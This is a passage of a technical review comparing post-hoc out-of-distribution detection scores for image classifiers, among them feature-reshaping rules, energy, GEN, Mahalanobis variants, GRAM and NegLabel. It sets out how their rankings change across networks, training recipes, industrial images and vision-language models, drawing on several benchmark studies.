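Redrawing the reference images shifts a score slightly, but using a different network or different OOD images can change which score is best. Most of the results so far come from researchers testing their own score on a few networks. Four larger studies from 2025 and 2026 each ran 21 or 22 scores under one protocol. Several of these scores alter the features before computing the energy, and their results vary especially strongly between networks.

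### Reshaping the features before computing the energy

ReAct, ASH and SCALE are post-hoc rules that change the features at test time, recompute the logits from them and use the energy score. Each has one constant to choose.

ReAct caps every feature at a threshold c, replacing z_i with min(z_i, c). The method's constant is a percentile, and c is the value at that percentile of the features on training images.

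For each input, ASH keeps the features above a chosen percentile of that input's features and sets the rest to zero. The ASH-S version then multiplies the remaining features by exp(Q/Q_p), where Q is the sum of all the features before pruning and Q_p is the sum of those kept. The ASH-B version instead gives the remaining features the same value. SCALE multiplies all the features by the same factor as ASH-S, without pruning any.

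The table applies the rules to two invented inputs whose four features have the same total. ReAct's cap is 4, and the other two rules compute their factor from the top half of the features. The totals are the logits of a class that weights all four features equally.

| Rule | Evenly spread input | Total | Concentrated input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 3, 2, 1) | 10 | (7, 2, 1, 0) | 10 |
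| ReAct | (4, 3, 2, 1) | 10 | (4, 2, 1, 0) | 7 |
| ASH-S | (16.7, 12.5, 0, 0) | 29.2 | (21.3, 6.1, 0, 0) | 27.3 |
| SCALE | (16.7, 12.5, 8.3, 4.2) | 41.7 | (21.3, 6.1, 3.0, 0) | 30.4 |

All three rules give the evenly spread input a higher score than the concentrated one. This helps if ID images have more evenly spread features than OOD images, as they do in the standard ResNet-50. On that network, Mondal and colleagues measured a far-OOD AUROC for ASH about ten points higher than the OpenOOD result for the softmax score, but the near-OOD AUROC was only about two points higher.

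*Towards Optimal Feature-Shaping Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhao et al., 2024) replaces such hand-made rules with an optimised one, OptFS. OptFS divides the range of feature values into many small intervals and multiplies every feature in an interval by the same factor. ReAct is close to a special case, in which the factor is 1 for features below the cap c and c/z_i for a feature z_i above it. OptFS has many fitted parameters, but it computes them directly from ID data and needs no OOD images. Zhao and colleagues report that it works on a wider range of networks than the hand-made rules do.

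### Changing the network

The hand-made rules transfer poorly to other networks. Rozumnyi and colleagues ran 21 detectors on eight ImageNet-1k classifiers. As OOD data they used 655 images from the validation set that belong to a definite class outside ImageNet-1k. Two annotators selected these from 2,597 doubtful images, and a third helped settle disagreements. More than half show a close relative of the original label, such as another dog breed, so this is a near-OOD test. The images were also collected in the same way as the ID data, so a detector can't succeed by recognising a different image source.

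The table gives FPR95 for seven of the detectors. Relative Mahalanobis++ is the Mahalanobis distance on length-normalised features minus the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all classes together.

| FPR95 | Softmax | Energy | GEN | ReAct | ASH-S | SCALE | Relative Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 85.8 | 88.9 | 86.3 | 96.9 | 86.4 | 86.3 | 80.2 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 78.0 | 70.8 | 74.2 | 71.1 | 95.9 | 77.7 | 69.2 |
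| ConvNeXtV2-L | 77.3 | 69.9 | 71.0 | 70.5 | 86.7 | 73.9 | 67.8 |
| SwinV2-B | 78.0 | 73.4 | 77.3 | 75.7 | 95.1 | 93.7 | 75.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.3 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 78.5 | 95.7 | 70.8 | 70.5 |
| DINOv2-g | 79.1 | 71.1 | 73.9 | 71.1 | 96.3 | 71.6 | 69.5 |
| EVA02-L | 70.5 | 67.2 | 67.0 | 66.7 | 87.2 | 68.2 | 65.0 |
| DINOv3-7B | 80.2 | 70.8 | 73.1 | 71.1 | 94.2 | 72.5 | 64.4 |

The first three rows are convolutional networks and the other five are transformers. ASH-S performs about as well as the softmax score on ResNet-50 but much worse on every other network. On DINOv2-g its AUROC is 47.6%, slightly below chance. SCALE is less predictable. It clearly beats energy on ViT-B/16, but on SwinV2-B its AUROC is 46.7%.

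ASH-S also fails on the two ConvNeXt networks, so the problem is not limited to transformers. A likely reason is that ConvNeXt and the transformers normalise their features at the end, which makes many of them negative, while ResNet-50 uses a ReLU, which makes all its features zero or positive. With negative features, the sums Q and Q_p can be small or negative, and their ratio no longer measures how evenly the activity is spread.

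Some version of the Mahalanobis score was best on six of the eight networks and within 2.3 points of the best on the other two, but its lead is usually small. With 655 images, the standard error of a single FPR95 figure can be nearly two points, although comparisons on the same images are somewhat more precise. Energy, which has nothing to estimate or tune, beat relative Mahalanobis++ on SwinV2-B and came within two points of it on ConvNeXt-B and DINOv2-g.

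The scores differ more clearly in AUROC. On EVA02-L it was 84.2% for relative Mahalanobis++, 77.9% for GEN, 74.4% for the softmax score and 68.9% for energy. On this network and three others, energy improved on the softmax score at the usual threshold but ranked the images worse overall.

No detector had an FPR95 below 64.4% on any of these classifiers, but on other test sets the choice of network made a large difference. On NINCO, a near-OOD set, the best of the 21 detectors had an FPR95 of 59.4% with ResNet-50 and 16.9% with EVA02-L. On OpenImage-O, a far-OOD set, the figures were 44.9% and 5.8%. Some of this gain may come from EVA02-L's pretraining on ImageNet-21k, which has many more classes and may have taught it about some of the objects that count as unfamiliar in the test.

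### Changing only the training recipe

The best score can also differ between networks with the same architecture. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 56 versions of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1k with different recipes. The recipes included adversarial training, many kinds of image augmentation, self-supervised pretraining and newer methods designed for high accuracy. The paper tested 21 detectors on eight OOD datasets and re-tuned their constants with a validation set that included OOD images.

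Averaged over all the detectors, AUROC rose with classifier accuracy up to the original recipe's 76.2% but fell slightly beyond that, contrary to the common belief that a more accurate classifier is a better basis for detection. Most of the networks below that accuracy were adversarially trained, so the rise may be due more to adversarial training than to accuracy.

Four of the recipes show how the decline affects particular scores. MixUp trains on blends of two images, and CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another. TorchVision 2 combines both with other forms of regularisation. The far-OOD dataset is iNaturalist.

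| Recipe | Accuracy | FPR95, MaxLogit | FPR95, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2 | 30.6 | 16.8 |
| MixUp | 77.6 | 57.7 | 40.5 |
| CutMix | 78.6 | 70.9 | 58.5 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9 | 77.5 | 88.6 |

ReAct beats MaxLogit by 14 points with the original recipe and loses by 11 with TorchVision 2. Changes in the features explain much of this reversal. The newer recipes make feature vectors shorter and less varied, and the share of features near zero is more than a hundred times as high with TorchVision 2 as with the original recipe. This weakens the difference in activity between ID and OOD images that ReAct relies on, and changing ReAct's percentile can't restore it.

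GEN did much better, with almost no decline at high accuracy. However, its two constants were re-tuned for the different networks, so this does not show that a single setting works for all of them. GRAM was also stable, with an average AUROC only 1.7 points lower than with the original recipe. It has no constants to tune, and it compares correlations between features at several layers with those seen in training.

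SCALE nevertheless had the best average rank, 5.2 out of 21, ahead of GRAM at 6.5. Only 10 of the 56 networks were trained with the newer high-accuracy recipes, so this average mostly reflects networks that suit SCALE better. For a recently trained ResNet-50, the results for those 10 networks are more relevant than the overall ranking.

Krumpl and colleagues broke down the variation in AUROC by source. The type of OOD data accounted for 34%, the training recipe alone for 10% and the detector alone for 7%. The interaction between recipe and detector accounted for 21%, more than their separate effects combined. Without near-OOD data, the interaction's share rose to about a third, because all the detectors do rather badly on near-OOD data and differ less there.

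The scores also differ in how well they separate misclassified ID images from OOD images. The softmax score had an AUROC of 90.7% for correctly classified ID images but 67.7% for misclassified ones. KNN had 89.1% and 84.0%, and GRAM had 89.7% for both. The softmax score is therefore weak at OOD detection partly because it also flags misclassified ID images, which can be useful if the aim is to catch any unreliable prediction.

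A smaller test with four ViT-B/16 recipes gave a similar result. KNN, GRAM and the relative Mahalanobis score remained fairly robust, while the scores that reshape features became much worse.

### Changing the images

Nearly all feature-reshaping methods were developed on ImageNet photographs. In *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 22 detectors on images from an industrial sorting machine, which photographs small objects, such as nuts and grains, as they fall in front of a uniform blue background. The dataset has 3.1 million images in 444 classes, and each image shows a different physical object.

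The study defines four classification tasks, ranging from one with seven kinds of almond product to one with 324 kinds of food. Foods outside the task are near-OOD, and objects such as glass and stones are far-OOD. The results are averages over the four tasks, three training runs and two small networks, a ResNet-18 and a compact transformer. The networks classified 93% to 96% of ID images correctly.

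| FPR95 / AUROC | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 59.8 / 77.6 | 48.6 / 84.7 |
| ReAct | 60.5 / 81.0 | 47.7 / 87.4 |
| ASH-S | 62.5 / 78.9 | 49.6 / 85.7 |
| SCALE | 60.9 / 79.5 | 46.6 / 86.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 48.2 / 82.3 | 36.9 / 87.8 |
| KNN | 43.8 / 84.3 | 33.6 / 92.5 |
| ViM | 45.4 / 85.5 | 32.4 / 93.6 |
| GRAM | 35.7 / 88.1 | 19.8 / 94.0 |

Reshaping the features raised AUROC by one to three points over plain energy but hardly changed FPR95. Scores that compare an input with statistics of the training features did much better. GRAM did best of these, perhaps because it uses several layers, but ViM and the Mahalanobis score also beat energy easily using only the last layer's features. The tuning images came from the same collection of non-food objects as the far-OOD test images, though from different classes. This should have favoured the scores with tunable constants, which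 makes their poor results more convincing.

Krumpl and colleagues attribute the reversal to how uniform the images are. Photographs of one kind of grain on a blue background vary much less than ImageNet photographs of one class, so their features form tighter groups and the feature statistics describe each class more accurately.

Energy also did surprisingly poorly when the OOD images were ordinary photographs from ImageNet, iNaturalist, Places365 and Textures. Its AUROC was 69.3%, lower than for unfamiliar foods, while the softmax score reached 81.0% and GRAM almost 100%. One possible reason is that such photographs can still produce large logits.

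The usual threshold also looks like a lenient test in this setting, since a factory can't normally discard 5% of its good food. When the threshold accepts 99% of ID objects, GRAM accepts 55% of near-OOD and 37% of far-OOD objects, while the softmax score accepts 88% and 83%. Even GRAM makes some mistakes that a person would not. In the almond task, it accepted 91% of wood pellets and 58% of cigarette butts at the 95% threshold.

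On ImageNet, errors in the test sets can also change the ranking. Rozumnyi and colleagues compared 11 popular OOD datasets with small samples of them from which other researchers had removed every image showing an ID class. With EVA02-L, the lowest FPR95 among the 21 detectors averaged 22.6% on the full datasets and 12.2% on the cleaned samples. The detector with the lowest FPR95 changed for seven of the 11 datasets, including SSB-hard, where it was ViM on the full dataset and energy on the cleaned sample. The samples contain only 151 to 383 images each, so some of these changes are probably due to chance.

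### How far the OOD data are from the training data

The best score can also depend on how unfamiliar the inputs are. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier divided OOD datasets into near, mid and far groups by their similarity to the ID data, as measured with CLIP. A dataset's group therefore depends on the ID data. House numbers are mid-OOD for CIFAR networks but far-OOD for a Tiny ImageNet network. Rather than averaging AUROCs, they ranked 22 scores and used a statistical test to find groups of top-ranked scores that did not differ significantly from one another.

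On the convolutional network VGG-13, energy and MaxLogit led for near-OOD data. For mid-OOD data, the leaders included energy and two scores based on geometry, CTM and fDBD. CTM uses the angle between a feature vector and the class means, and fDBD estimates the distance to the classifier's decision boundaries. For far-OOD data, the leaders were CTM, fDBD and NNGuide, which combines energy with the similarity to nearby training features.

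On a fine-tuned vision transformer, no type of score dominated on near-OOD data. On mid-OOD and far-OOD data, the top scores included ones that measure how much of a feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training features. Combining the mid and far groups would have hidden some of this pattern. For the transformer on CIFAR-100, eight scores tied for first on the combined group, while the separate groups had different winners.

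Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier relate these differences to neural collapse, a state in which the features of each class cluster tightly around their mean and the class means line up with the classifier's weights. VGG-13 was much closer to this state than the transformer. After collapse, a class mean represents its class well, which suits a score like CTM. Networks with similar collapse measurements also tended to have similar score rankings, but nobody has yet tested this correlation by varying the degree of collapse while holding everything else fixed.

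Rankings also change with the size of the dataset. Mahalanobis++ beat the ordinary Mahalanobis score in most tests on smaller datasets but rarely reached the top group. Across 47 ImageNet models, Mahalanobis++ was the single best score in 34% of cases, more often than any other.

### Softmax, energy, GEN and the best estimated score

Two of the four studies report figures for all the scores most relevant here. The next table gives FPR95 and AUROC, with the Fi-ImageNet-1k figures averaged over the eight classifiers. Here, "estimated" scores are those that use statistics of the ID training data.

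| FPR95 / AUROC | Softmax | Energy | GEN | Best estimated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fi-ImageNet-1k, near-OOD | 78.4 / 74.0 | 73.3 / 73.3 | 74.9 / 76.1 | Relative Mahalanobis++: 70.3 / 79.6 |
| ICONIC-444, near-OOD | 68.8 / 79.9 | 59.8 / 77.6 | 57.3 / 81.7 | GRAM: 35.7 / 88.1 |
| ICONIC-444, far-OOD | 60.7 / 85.9 | 48.6 / 84.7 | 46.3 / 87.4 | GRAM: 19.8 / 94.0 |

The estimated scores lead in every row, but by much less on Fi-ImageNet-1k than on the industrial images. Energy is always better than the softmax score on FPR95 but slightly worse on AUROC, so which of the two ranks higher depends on the measure used.

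GEN has the highest AUROC of the three scores computed from the logits. It leads energy by 2.8 points on Fi-ImageNet-1k, 4.1 on near-OOD industrial images and 2.7 on far-OOD ones. These leads are smaller than the average of 5.7 points that Liu, Lochman and Zach, who proposed GEN, found in their own tests. Energy has the lower FPR95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k, however.

The other two studies don't give comparable figures, but in their rankings no one kind of score is best in every setting. Energy did well on near-OOD data with VGG-13, and SCALE had the best average rank on the ResNet-50s. The advantage of estimated scores is clearest with transformers, newer training recipes and uniform images.

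All four comparisons are more independent than tests by a score's inventors, but not fully independent. Krumpl and colleagues included their own ATS score in both of their studies, though it came first in neither. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier propose a way to filter features but evaluate it separately from the main ranking. Rozumnyi and colleagues propose a method for models that use text, but none of the 21 scores they compared was their own.

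### Words as outliers

That method goes below the 64.4% floor on Fi-ImageNet-1k. A model such as CLIP can compare an image with names of things outside the ID classes as well as with the class names. The NegLabel score is the share of the total similarity that falls on the ID names:

s(x) = Σ_c a(x, t_c) / [Σ_c a(x, t_c) + Σ_m a(x, n_m)]

Here t_c are the ID names, n_m are the negative names, and a is exp(s/0.01), where s is the cosine similarity between image and name and 0.01 is the temperature. One image in the dataset shows a Denison barb, an aquarium fish that ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray. Suppose its terms for the ID names add up to 3 and its terms for the negative names add up to 1, which gives a score of 3/4 = 0.75. Adding "Denison barb" to the negative names might contribute another 8, which lowers the score to 3/12 = 0.25.

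Rozumnyi and colleagues kept this formula fixed and changed only the list of negative names. The table shows average FPR95 over eight vision-language models. NINCO's images resemble the ID classes less than Fi-ImageNet-1k's images do, and iNaturalist's plant photographs are far-OOD.

| Negative names | Fi-ImageNet-1k | NINCO | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| General dictionary words unlike the ID names | 74.6 | 44.9 | 1.2 |
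| Close relatives of each ID class, written by GPT-5.4 | 58.6 | 50.4 | 40.4 |
| Both lists | 58.8 | 40.7 | 5.2 |
| The correct names of the OOD images | 13.8 | 5.3 | – |

The words work best when they are about as closely related to the in-distribution classes as the OOD images are, so they have much the same role as the outlier data in energy fine-tuning. The best single model with a usable list had an FPR95 of 51% on Fi-ImageNet-1k. The last row requires knowing the answers, so it is not a usable detector, but it shows that the models' representations contain enough information to detect most of these images.

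### Combining scores or choosing among them

If different scores suit different inputs, combining them might avoid having to choose. ViM and NNGuide already combine energy with information from the features, and neither fits the combination to OOD images. ViM adds the two, with a weight computed from ID training data, while NNGuide multiplies them and so needs no weight.

The results of scores that combine energy with other information vary as much as those of single scores. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, ViM had an average AUROC of 77.6% and NNGuide 76.6%, compared with 73.3% for energy alone, but their average FPR95 was about four points worse than energy's. On the industrial images, ViM's FPR95 was better than energy's by 14 points on near-OOD data and 16 points on far-OOD data.

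Fitting the weights to OOD data does not clearly solve the problem, since the fitted sums in Lee and Kang's experiments performed little or no better than a fixed formula on unseen OOD datasets. HEAT's equally weighted sum needs no OOD data, but nobody has tested it across this many networks.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried choosing among scores instead of combining them. They used logistic regression to predict which of the 22 scores would be competitive for a trained network, based on eight measurements of neural collapse in its features and weights. They fitted the regressions on VGG-13 networks and applied them to ResNet-18 networks trained on the same datasets. For each network, the method produced a list of about eight scores. Compared with the strongest single fixed choice, the best score on the list reduced the gap to the best of all 22 by 55% for near-OOD data, 75% for mid-OOD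 data and 80% for far-OOD data.

Much of that gain comes from having eight scores to choose from. For near-OOD data, the average shortfall was 2.08 for the strongest fixed choice, 1.46 for a random list of eight and 0.93 for the predicted list. On the 47 ImageNet models, the predicted list did no better than a random one. Someone without OOD data would also not know which of the eight scores to use. The method needs no OOD results for the new network, but it does need them from earlier networks to fit its regressions.

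### Scores that the large comparisons leave out

None of the four studies includes ConjNorm, HEAT, AbeT, VOS, energy fine-tuning or OptFS. GEM, LogitGap, ATLI and VarRatio are also missing, as are two recent ensembles, TriScore and the Multi-Method Ensemble. AbeT, VOS and energy fine-tuning are impractical to include because they require training the classifier in a special way, and the comparisons mostly use networks that are already trained.

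That reason does not apply to ConjNorm, HEAT and OptFS, which work on a finished network. Without them, these comparisons test flexibility mainly through scores with one or two constants, such as GEN and SCALE, and provide almost no evidence about scores with many learned parameters. HEAT would be a particularly useful addition because, on every network, its corrected score could be compared with the Gaussian score it starts from. ConjNorm would need a new value of p for each network, and comparing those values across the 56 ResNet-50s would show how much p depends on training alone.
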